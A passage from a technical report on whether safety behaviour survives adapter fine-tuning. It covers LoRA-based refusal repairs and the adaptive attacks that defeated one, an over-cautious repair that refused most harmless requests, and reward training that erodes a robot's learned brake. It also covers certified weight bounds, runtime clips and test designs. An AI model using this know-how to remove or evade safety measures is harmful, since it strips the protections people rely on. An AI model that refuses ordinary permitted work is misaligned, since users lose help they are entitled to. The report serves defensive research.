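Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, try to keep more of what the adapter learned. Like Hsu and colleagues, they start from the difference V between two versions of a model, but they consider the directions of its inputs as well as its outputs. They split each update into four parts, depending on whether its inputs, its outputs, both or neither match V. They leave the part that matches on both sides alone and multiply each other part by

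1 ÷ (1 + E ÷ E_ref)

E is that part's energy, the sum of its squared entries. E_ref is the energy of the matching part plus 5% of the total energy. If the matching part holds 10% of the energy and one other part holds the remaining 90%, the other part's multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9 ÷ 0.15), or one seventh.

The multiplier is at least 1/21 and depends only on the proportions of the update, so if training makes the whole update ten times larger, the corrected update is ten times larger too. CSULoRA therefore has no equivalent of the cap on singular values that kept "drive" under its limit in the worked example. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe CSULoRA as a practical correction, not a formal guarantee.

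They tested it on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions mixed with 1,000 harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model didn't refuse, then its score for following instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7%, 73.6 | 2.5%, 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6%, 83.0 | 48.9%, 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1%, 80.9 | 4.0%, 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6%, 81.6 | 54.6%, 85.0 |
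| CSULoRA | 1.7%, 79.2 | 1.4%, 85.8 |

CSULoRA left both models refusing slightly more than they had originally. On Llama, it kept about 60% of LoRA's gain in following instructions, and on Gemma it lost nothing. The two older methods did much worse than their original results suggested. Safe LoRA failed completely on one model and worked well on the other at the same threshold. SaLoRA may have done worse because it had only 64 safety examples instead of about 300. The experiments used a single random seed and identified refusals by matching a list of phrases, so small differences between methods mean little.

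A method that works on one network but fails on another is hard to rely on in a robot, particularly when nobody has tested it on robot skills.

### Does the direction matter, or only the size?

A projection also makes an update smaller, and a smaller update does less damage whatever its direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* separates the effect of size from the effect of direction. Lee and colleagues removed refusal from Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful examples, then repaired the model with a projection like Safe LoRA's at its strongest setting, which left 8% to 17% of the update's size. For comparison, they shrank the original update to the same size without changing its direction.

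They also repeated the test with two attacks designed to defeat a different repair. The table shows the refusal rate after each correction. Before correction, the rate was between 0% and 6%.

| How the model lost its refusal | After projection | After plain shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, adapters on all layer types | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary training, adapters on attention only | 80–94% | 28–70% |
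| First adaptive attack | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Second adaptive attack | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The update's direction clearly mattered after ordinary training, but after the adaptive attacks, the projection did no better than multiplying the update by a small number. Neither attack was designed to defeat the projection, so these results don't show how well it would withstand one that was. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works might get around it.

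The strength of the correction mattered too. At a threshold of 0.5, the projection restored refusal to at most 4% after ordinary training. Safe LoRA failed on Llama at the same threshold in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' comparison. They didn't compare CSULoRA with plain shrinking, so shrinking may also explain part of its success.

Cutting an update to a tenth of its size would probably also remove much of what the adapter had learned about its task. Lee and colleagues' projection test couldn't measure this loss, because its training data were all harmful and there was no useful task to preserve.

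The repair that the adaptive attacks targeted deletes the two strongest directions of each update. After short training on attention layers, it brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in four models, while deleting two random directions never brought refusal above 26%. Even without an attacker, the repair restored less refusal after longer training. With adapters on all layer types in Llama, refusal after the repair averaged 85% after one pass through the data, 71% after three and 34% after eight. One of the adaptive attacks reduced refusal after the repair to zero.

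Lee and colleagues also tried to predict when the repair would fail by measuring how evenly each update spread over its directions. They set the warning threshold to give few false alarms on harmless updates, and the measure detected only 3 of 14 failures. Ten of the eleven missed failures came from ordinary fine-tuning.

The fall with longer training is the more worrying result for robots, which often train for millions of steps. If engineers correct an adapter between rounds, a reward for deliveries per hour can lead the next round of training to restore whatever the correction removed.

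### How far can a bounded adapter move the command?

Engineers can instead limit how much the adapter changes the skill's output. In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) froze large robot policies that had learned from demonstrations and trained a small residual policy whose output is added to the frozen policy's. A squashing function keeps each number in the residual's output between −1 and 1, and that number is then multiplied by a constant α. (This α is unrelated to the one in LoRA's scaling factor.) Each number in the robot's command therefore stays within α of the frozen policy's.

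Yuan and colleagues added the bound to help the robot learn, not to keep it safe. Without a bound, random exploration made the robot fail at delicate tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole with 3 millimetres of clearance. The robot earned reward only for success, so it learned nothing when it kept failing. They also applied the residual on a growing share of steps during training. Across eight simulated tasks, the method raised most of the frozen policies to nearly perfect performance. A suitable bound can therefore help learning when the frozen skill is already nearly right.

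The bound also protects a constraint under one condition. Write π(s) for the frozen skill's speed in situation s and L for the limit. The adapted speed is at most π(s) + α, so it is certain to stay within the limit only if

L − π(s) ≥ α

The left side is the skill's **safety margin**, and it must be at least α. When a person is beside the hospital robot, the frozen skill's speed is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the margin is 0.1.

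| α | Highest speed beside a person | Within the limit? | Highest speed in an empty corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | No | 1.3 |

The last column shows that a bound tight enough to be safe beside people also stops the robot from going more than 10% faster where nobody is around. Letting α grow in empty corridors would avoid this, but the robot would then need to tell reliably when a corridor was empty.

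Engineers could apply the same bound to a LoRA adapter by running the frozen and adapted skills on the same input and clipping the difference between their outputs to α. This takes twice the computation, which is practical for a small skill but probably not for a model with billions of weights.

### When is the margin smaller than it looks?

The condition has to hold in every situation where the limit applies, so α must be small enough for the smallest margin. If the planner can raise g from 1 to 1.05, the frozen speed beside a person rises to 0.15 and the margin halves, which makes an α of 0.1 too large. A skill that already breaks its limit somewhere has no margin there, and no positive α will make it safe.

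A small α can also look safer than it is, because many robot policies produce commands on a scale from −1 to 1. If 1 stands for 1.5 metres per second, an α of 0.1 allows a change of 0.15 metres per second, which is more than the hospital robot's margin.

Repeated training can use up the margin as well. Suppose engineers freeze the adapted skill each month and train a new residual on top of it. Each version stays within α of the previous one, but after k months the skill can be up to kα from the original. The engineers can avoid this by always measuring the bound from the original skill.

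Small deviations also add up over time when a constraint concerns position. A speed limit applies afresh at every moment, so going 0.05 too fast now doesn't make the robot go faster later. Distance from a person is different. Suppose the residual can change the turning rate by up to 0.1 radians per second while the robot travels at speed v. After t seconds, the robot may have drifted sideways by about

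½ × v × α × t²

At 1 metre per second, that is 5 centimetres after one second, 20 after two and 80 after four. A path meant to clear someone by half a metre could lead into them, even though no turning command was off by more than 0.1.

The frozen skill may correct some of the drift, because it keeps reading its sensors. In a simple case, the residual pushes the robot sideways at α metres per second, and the skill pushes it back at k metres per second for every metre of drift. The drift stops growing at α/k metres, where the two speeds balance. With α at 0.1 and k at 0.5, a distance constraint needs a margin of 20 centimetres, even though the bound on each command looks small.

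That calculation assumes that the frozen skill still reacts sensibly after the robot has drifted. Yuan and colleagues point out that the small errors of a policy trained on demonstrations can accumulate until the robot reaches situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. Their residual is meant to bring the robot back with small corrections, but a residual trained to increase deliveries per hour could push it further away. Engineers therefore need to know the skill's margin in every situation the adapted robot can reach, including those it would never reach with the frozen skill alone.

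A bound on one quantity can also allow a large change in another. In *Residual Compliant Policy*, the residual shifts the position a robot arm aims for, and a controller pulls the arm towards that position like a spring. If the arm is pressing steadily against something, a shift of α changes the force by the spring's stiffness times α. At an illustrative stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a shift of 1 centimetre adds 10 newtons. The frozen policy switches between a soft mode and a stiff one, so a shift that is harmless in the soft mode could press too hard in the stiff one. The arm completed its task in all 40 trials with the residual, compared with 35 of 40 for the frozen policy alone, but the trials didn't test a force limit.

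### Certifying a range of weights

Another approach is to calculate, before any new training, how far each weight can move without breaking the constraint. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for doing this. The method searches for the largest region around the current weights in which every network meets a stated requirement. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left the region back to the region's edge. The guarantee then holds regardless of the data or training algorithm.

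The simplest region is a box, which gives every weight its own lower and upper limit. In "drive", let each of the three weights in the speed row move by at most w. When a person is beside the robot on a straight path, the input is (1, 1, 0), so the speed can rise by at most 2w. On a bend, the input is (1, 1, 1), so the speed can rise by at most 3w. This rise must stay within the margin of 0.1, so w can be at most about 0.033. If training tries to change the brake weight from −0.9 to −0.5, the method sets it to −0.867. The weights in the turning row don't affect the speed, so they can move freely.

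For a network with several layers, interval bound propagation passes lower and upper bounds through each layer in turn. It never underestimates the danger but often overestimates it, because it assumes that every weight takes its worst value at once. In a final layer with 400 inputs, all close to 1, keeping the speed within 0.1 of its original value would limit each weight to a change of 0.00025. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the bounds get looser in deeper and wider networks, and that early layers can become practically frozen.

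Anisimov and colleagues turned this into SafeAdapt, a method for reinforcement learning. It starts with a rule that marks which actions are unsafe in which states, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice. A program uses this rule to list every state with at least one unsafe action. It then finds a box of weights within which the agent's preferred action is safe in all of those states.

The program checks that the safe actions have a high enough combined probability for every set of weights in the box. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 75%. Above that, at least one safe action must have a probability above 25% and the unsafe action must be below 25%, so the agent's most likely action is safe. Training then proceeds as usual, except that the method clips the weights into the box after each step.

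Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them. The table shows averages over ten runs of their frozen-lake test on a four-by-four grid.

| Training on the new lake | Listed states with a safe action, old lake | Crossings without a fall, old lake | Reached the goal, old lake | Reached the goal, new lake |
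|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

With EWC, the agent still chose safely in 94% of the listed states, but 40% of crossings ended in a hole because one bad choice on the route can cause a fall. An agent trained with a penalty can therefore keep most of a constraint and still fail often. SafeAdapt kept the whole constraint and learned to cross the new lake as well as EWC did.

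The difference was smaller in a second test, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After either ordinary fine-tuning or EWC, the agent's choice was safe in 93% of the listed states, although it never picked a poisoned apple in test runs of the old task. SafeAdapt again reached 100% and matched the best reward on the new task.

### What does the certificate assume?

Even the largest lake had only 64 squares, and the agent chose among four moves. At that size, SafeAdapt's performance on the new lake fell slightly. The guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions, a correct rule for marking the unsafe ones, and at least one safe action in each listed state. The original agent must also pass the safety check before training starts, and the agent must always take its most likely action instead of choosing at random.

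The guarantee also covers only the old task, not any new holes in the new lake. In the frozen-lake test, the agent's input included which lake it was on, and this made it easier to keep the two behaviours separate. The hospital robot's input would not distinguish the old task from the new one if engineers wanted it to drive faster down the same corridors, past the same people.

Nobody can list every reading that a laser scanner might produce. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a statistical alternative, which is to check the box on a random sample of N situations and allow for sampling error. For a failure rate, with 95% confidence, the allowance is

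√(ln 20 ÷ 2N)

If a check of 1,000 sampled situations finds no failures anywhere in the box, it certifies only that the average failure rate is below 3.9%. Certifying a rate below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million situations. The sample must also come from the conditions in which the robot will work, and a reward that changes where the robot goes can change those conditions.

A short search found no one who had certified a LoRA adapter in this way, though such work may exist. In the closest case, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze several language models, trained a single layer on top of each to recognise hate speech, and certified a box for that layer's weights. The layer could then learn from new datasets with a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first one. Like an adapter, the layer is a small trainable part added to a large frozen model. But it is not a low-rank change inside the model,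 and the certificate covers accuracy, not a limit on behaviour.

Engineers could in principle certify a LoRA adapter by limiting the entries of A and B. If no entry of A exceeds a in size and no entry of B exceeds b, then no entry of BA exceeds r × a × b, where r is the rank and the scaling factor is 1. Keeping that product below w keeps the whole adapter inside the box. This is stricter than necessary, so it would leave even less room for learning. Clipping the entries of BA directly doesn't work well, because the clipped matrix may no longer have a low rank. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, but clipping its entries at 2 gives the rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), which have rank 2.

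A certified box has a clear advantage over a limit on rank when a skill is updated repeatedly. Twelve monthly low-rank updates can add up to a high-rank change, but the box's guarantee still holds if every update stays inside it. That makes certification worth pursuing for skills much smaller than the networks people now adapt with LoRA.

### Enforcing the limit outside the adapter

Enforced constraints give the strongest protection. Clips, overrides and recovery policies like the one in *SLowRL* work whatever the adapter's rank, direction or size, as long as nothing later changes their output. They also don't limit learning much. For example, if a speed clip applies only near people, the adapter can still improve the robot's driving everywhere else.

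The guarantee depends on the rule and its sensors. A clip also acts on commands, and the robot takes time to respond to them. Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second. It travels 0.3 metres before it starts braking and another 1.1 before it slows to 0.2 metres per second. A clip that acts when a person is 2 metres away therefore leaves enough room, but one that acts at 1 metre is too late, even if it works perfectly. Overrides also have to act early enough, and Anisimov and colleagues note that they typically depend on a model of how the robot's surroundings behave.

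A recovery policy must also be able to rescue the robot from the state it is in when the policy takes over. If the policy is a trained network, freezing it keeps it from getting worse but doesn't prove that it works.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Anisimov and colleagues object that runtime overrides may hide the loss of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. The loss would show only if the clip failed or someone installed the same skill on a robot without one.

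The hidden loss matters because a learned brake and a clip can back each other up. Suppose the clip misses one person in 1,000, the learned brake fails for one in 100, and the failures are independent. The robot then passes one person in 100,000 at full speed. If training erases the brake, that rate rises a hundredfold to one in 1,000, and an observer would probably not notice the change.

This is a good reason to keep the learned brake, but it doesn't justify leaving out the clip. If the brake erodes, the robot is still far safer with a working clip than without one.

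Engineers can also reduce the erosion by subtracting some reward whenever the clip acts. Because the clip holds the robot at 0.2, a skill output above 0.2 brings no extra deliveries, so even a small penalty makes it earn less reward than an output of 0.2. Training therefore favors keeping the skill's own output at or below 0.2, though not at the original 0.1. The penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it is only part of the reward.

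A bounded adapter gives more reliable backup. If α is 0.1 and the frozen skill has its full margin, the adapted skill stays within 0.2 beside a person even when the clip's sensor fails. The clip covers cases where the margin was smaller than the engineers thought. Using both reduces speed somewhat in empty corridors, which seems reasonable in a hospital.

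## How can one test whether a constraint survived?

Engineers can train the skill with a reward function that rewards breaking the constraint, then check the skill's commands in situations where the constraint applies. Task success is a poor guide to whether the constraint survived, because a robot can reach its goal unsafely. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large robot models on 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe way to reach the goal. The models reached the goal in about a third of runs, and 71% of the successful runs were unsafe.

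### Which versions of the skill should engineers compare?

Suppose the hospital robot's "drive" skill has learned to stay at or below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person. Engineers could compare seven versions of it:

| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Frozen skill | How often the original breaks the limit |
| LoRA at ranks 1, 8 and 64, on all layers | Whether rank matters |
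| LoRA at rank 8, only in the part that processes sensor data | Whether placement matters |
| LoRA at rank 8, only in the part that produces motor commands | Whether placement matters |
| Full fine-tuning | Whether adapters protect the limit at all |

Each of the six trainable versions needs to be trained separately under two rewards. The first gives 1 for a delivery and subtracts 0.01 for every second of the trip. On the lobby route, ignoring people cuts the trip from 40 seconds to 20, which raises the reward by 0.2. The second reward is the same, except that it subtracts nothing for time spent within 2 metres of a person. Passing people faster then earns nothing extra, as long as the training method doesn't discount later rewards. If the brake erodes only under the first reward, the incentive is the cause. If it erodes under both, training is also damaging it by accident.

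The engineers should also train each combination with and without a fixed clip on the final speed, a comparison that *SLowRL* did not make for LoRA. After training, they should test every version in simulation with the clip on and off, and record both the speed the skill outputs and the speed the robot reaches. They should keep the planner fixed at first, so that every version encounters the same people, and can let it learn in a second round.

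Six versions, two rewards and two clip settings make 24 combinations, and running each five times makes 120 training runs. That is practical for a small skill. In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) trained simulated robot arms to work near moving people, and 1,000 training steps took about 17.6 seconds on ten processor cores. At that speed, 120 runs of two million steps would take 49 days on one ten-core machine, or five days on ten machines.

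### How can they separate rank from size?

Adapters of different ranks usually change the skill by different amounts after equal training time. Engineers can correct for this by running each skill on W₀ + sΔW, where ΔW is the trained update, and choosing s for each adapter so that the scaled updates are all the same size.

No single measure of an update's size is enough. A rank-1 update with a singular value of 2 has the same energy as a rank-4 update with four singular values of 1, because the squared singular values add up to 4 in both cases. But for inputs of the same size, the rank-1 update can change the output twice as much on the input it affects most. The engineers should therefore match energy in one comparison and the largest singular value in another.

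Shrinking an update also removes some of what the skill learned. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety comparisons should start from a fixed goal for the new task. For "drive", the engineers could save copies of each version throughout training and compare the first copy of each that reaches the goal. The goal must be one the robot can reach without speeding past people, such as a shorter trip through empty corridors.

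If models fine-tuned with rank-1 adapters break the limit less often than fully fine-tuned models at ordinary settings, but not in the matched comparisons, then smaller or fewer training steps would protect the brake equally well. If the advantage remains in every matched comparison, low rank itself probably helps.

### What should they measure?

The best model for the main measure is the critical-state safety rate that Anisimov and colleagues used to test SafeAdapt. They call a state safety-critical if at least one action available in it is unsafe. The rate is

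critical states where the skill's most likely action is safe ÷ all critical states

For "drive", every state with a person within 2 metres is critical, because the robot could always go too fast there. Engineers can't list all these states, but they can build a fixed sample of 3,000 by combining ten distances, twelve directions, five target distances and five sharpnesses of bend. They feed the same sensor readings to every version and count how often the proposed speed is 0.5 or less.

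Averaging compliance over whole trips would hide the problem, because a robot that spends 5% of its time near people and speeds past all of them still obeys its speed limit 95% of the time.

A fixed sample can miss states that only a retrained robot reaches, such as arriving beside someone at full speed. The engineers should add states from each version's own test runs, then rescore every version on the combined list. They also need to count violations on complete trips, because one bad choice can spoil a whole trip, as it did on the frozen lake.

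On complete trips, violations should be counted per encounter with a person. Suppose one version passes 100 people on 100 trips and speeds past 10 of them. Another gets stuck on half of its 100 trips, passes 50 people and speeds past 8. The second has fewer violations per trip but more per person passed, 16% against 10%. Luo and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results. The model that least often left objects in an unsafe final state completed only 11% of its tasks, so it may rarely have got far enough to do so.

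A test should also measure how severe each violation is. In their survey of robot-model safety, Li and colleagues point out that a plain collision rate treats all collisions alike. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each violation from 0 to 1 by dividing the excess over the limit by a fixed "severe" excess. If the limit for "drive" is 0.5 metres per second and 1.0 counts as severe, passing someone at 0.55 scores 0.1, and passing at 1.0 or more scores 1. The robot's log must cover every control step because violations can be brief. In at least half of the tabletop runs that broke a force limit, the robot never exceeded it for more than one step at a time.

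### How many trials are enough?

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Trials, all without a violation | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
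| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot with no violations in 300 trials could therefore still speed past one person in 100, or two people a day if it passes 200 people daily. Published tests are often smaller. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, ran 10 trials of each task for each trained model, and Fan and colleagues ran 200 for each model on each set of tabletop tasks.

The formula assumes independent trials. The engineers learn much less from 300 drives past the same person in the same corridor than from 300 different encounters.

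Comparing two versions takes more trials than checking one. If the frozen skill fails 1% of the time and an adapted one fails 2%, the engineers need about 2,300 encounters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulation makes this practical, because every trial can start with a person nearby.

Testing one trained skill more times doesn't show what the next training run will produce. By the same formula, if the brake survives all five repeated training runs, up to 45% of future runs could still lose it.

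### Five checks on a proposed defence

Engineers may also want to test a defence, such as freezing the layers that seem to carry the brake. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* lists five checks for defences that locate a behaviour inside a model and protect that place. They apply to skills as follows:

1. Assume that the trainer knows the defence. Nobody may want the robot to speed, but training on a reward can find a way around frozen layers much as an attacker would. The engineers should tune the remaining layers for the highest reward and train until it stops rising.
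2. Report a range of conditions. Freezing Llama's lower layers, for example, worked only against a few harmful examples. For "drive", the engineers can vary the length of training, the reward for each second saved and the number of people on the route.
3. Check for over-caution. One repair raised a language model's refusal rate to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless requests. Similarly, a robot that crawls everywhere never breaks a speed limit, so its speed in empty corridors matters too. Cui and colleagues made a check of this kind by removing the obstacles from some tasks. The robot model π0.5 then moved straight to its target instead of repeating the detours it had learned.
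4. Compare the defence with a matched control. If freezing two layers helps, freezing two others should help less. If a correction to the adapter helps, it should do better than shrinking the adapter by the same amount.
5. Give the defender something to observe. The engineers could record how often the clip has to slow the robot, set an alarm level using harmless training runs, and count how many damaged skills the alarm catches. The warning measure for language models failed this check.

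### How can a careful test still mislead?

A test can miss a broken constraint if it uses the wrong inputs. Gulati and Raval's rank-8 model looked almost unharmed on questions without images but was badly misaligned on questions with images. Similarly, a brake test that uses only people standing still could miss a failure to slow down for someone walking.

The score can also measure the wrong thing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* used one scorer for refusal and another for harm, and their results conflicted on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests (about 11%). In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, but the harm scorer rated it safe. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on general instructions, the share of harmful responses fell while the share of requests it complied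 with rose.

Counting how often the robot brakes would create the same confusion. A robot that always slows from 1.5 to 0.8 metres per second brakes on every approach but still exceeds the speed limit, while one that approaches at 0.4 metres per second stays within the limit without braking.

The scorer shouldn't rely on the robot's own perception either. If an adapter makes the camera network miss people, the robot's log will show no one nearby and no violations. Luo and colleagues scored their runs from the simulator's exact positions and contacts, which were not available to the robot's models. They compared the scores with human judgements of 240 videos. People agreed with 96% of the violations that the scorer reported, and the scorer caught 99% of those that people saw.

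### Which existing benchmarks could host the test?

Li and colleagues summarise 17 robot safety benchmarks, on topics such as attacks, hazardous instructions and unfamiliar scenes. They describe none that measures whether safety survives further training, but several existing benchmarks could supply the tasks and scoring for such a test.

For small skills, the closest fit is Thumm and colleagues' set of eight tasks, in which simulated robot arms work near people whose movements come from recordings. Engineers can change the reward, and the simulator records dangerous contact with a person. An optional safety shield stops the arm before a possible collision or, for tasks such as handovers, slows it to 5 millimetres per second before contact. Engineers could train a skill to move slowly near people, freeze it, and then train each version with the shield on and off. But the recorded people don't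 step back when the arm comes too close. The pick-and-place task also has only 12 recordings, so thousands of trials would not be fully independent.

Large robot models need different tasks. The tasks used by Cui and colleagues include working beside a person and reaching around a hand that holds an object. Their evaluation ends an episode as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule. Engineers would have to turn this off during training, because losing the rest of the episode already penalizes the violation. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares a model with and without added safety mechanisms on SafeLIBERO, which places obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. SafeLIBERO would suit the comparison of overrides, although its hazards are obstacles and not people.

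Fan and colleagues have run something close to the proposed test in reverse. They collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, each with a safe run and an unsafe run from the same starting position, and trained LoRA adapters to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Swapping the labels would train the adapters to prefer unsafe runs, and random labels would provide a neutral comparison. Repeating this at several ranks and with full fine-tuning would show how easily each method erodes the model's existing safety. The scoring doesn't yet cover distance from people, so engineers would have to add that rule to test a brake.

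The tasks must also leave the robot a safe way to succeed. In one of the kitchen tasks that Fan and colleagues scored, every successful run by every model broke a limit, so a violation on that task doesn't show whether the model lost the constraint or couldn't have succeeded without breaking it.

None of the candidate tasks above tests how fast a robot drives past people. The two-legged runner that Coursey and colleagues used is closer to "drive", because it has a speed limit and is rewarded for exceeding it. Engineers would first have to train the runner to obey the limit, then freeze its weights and add the adapters.
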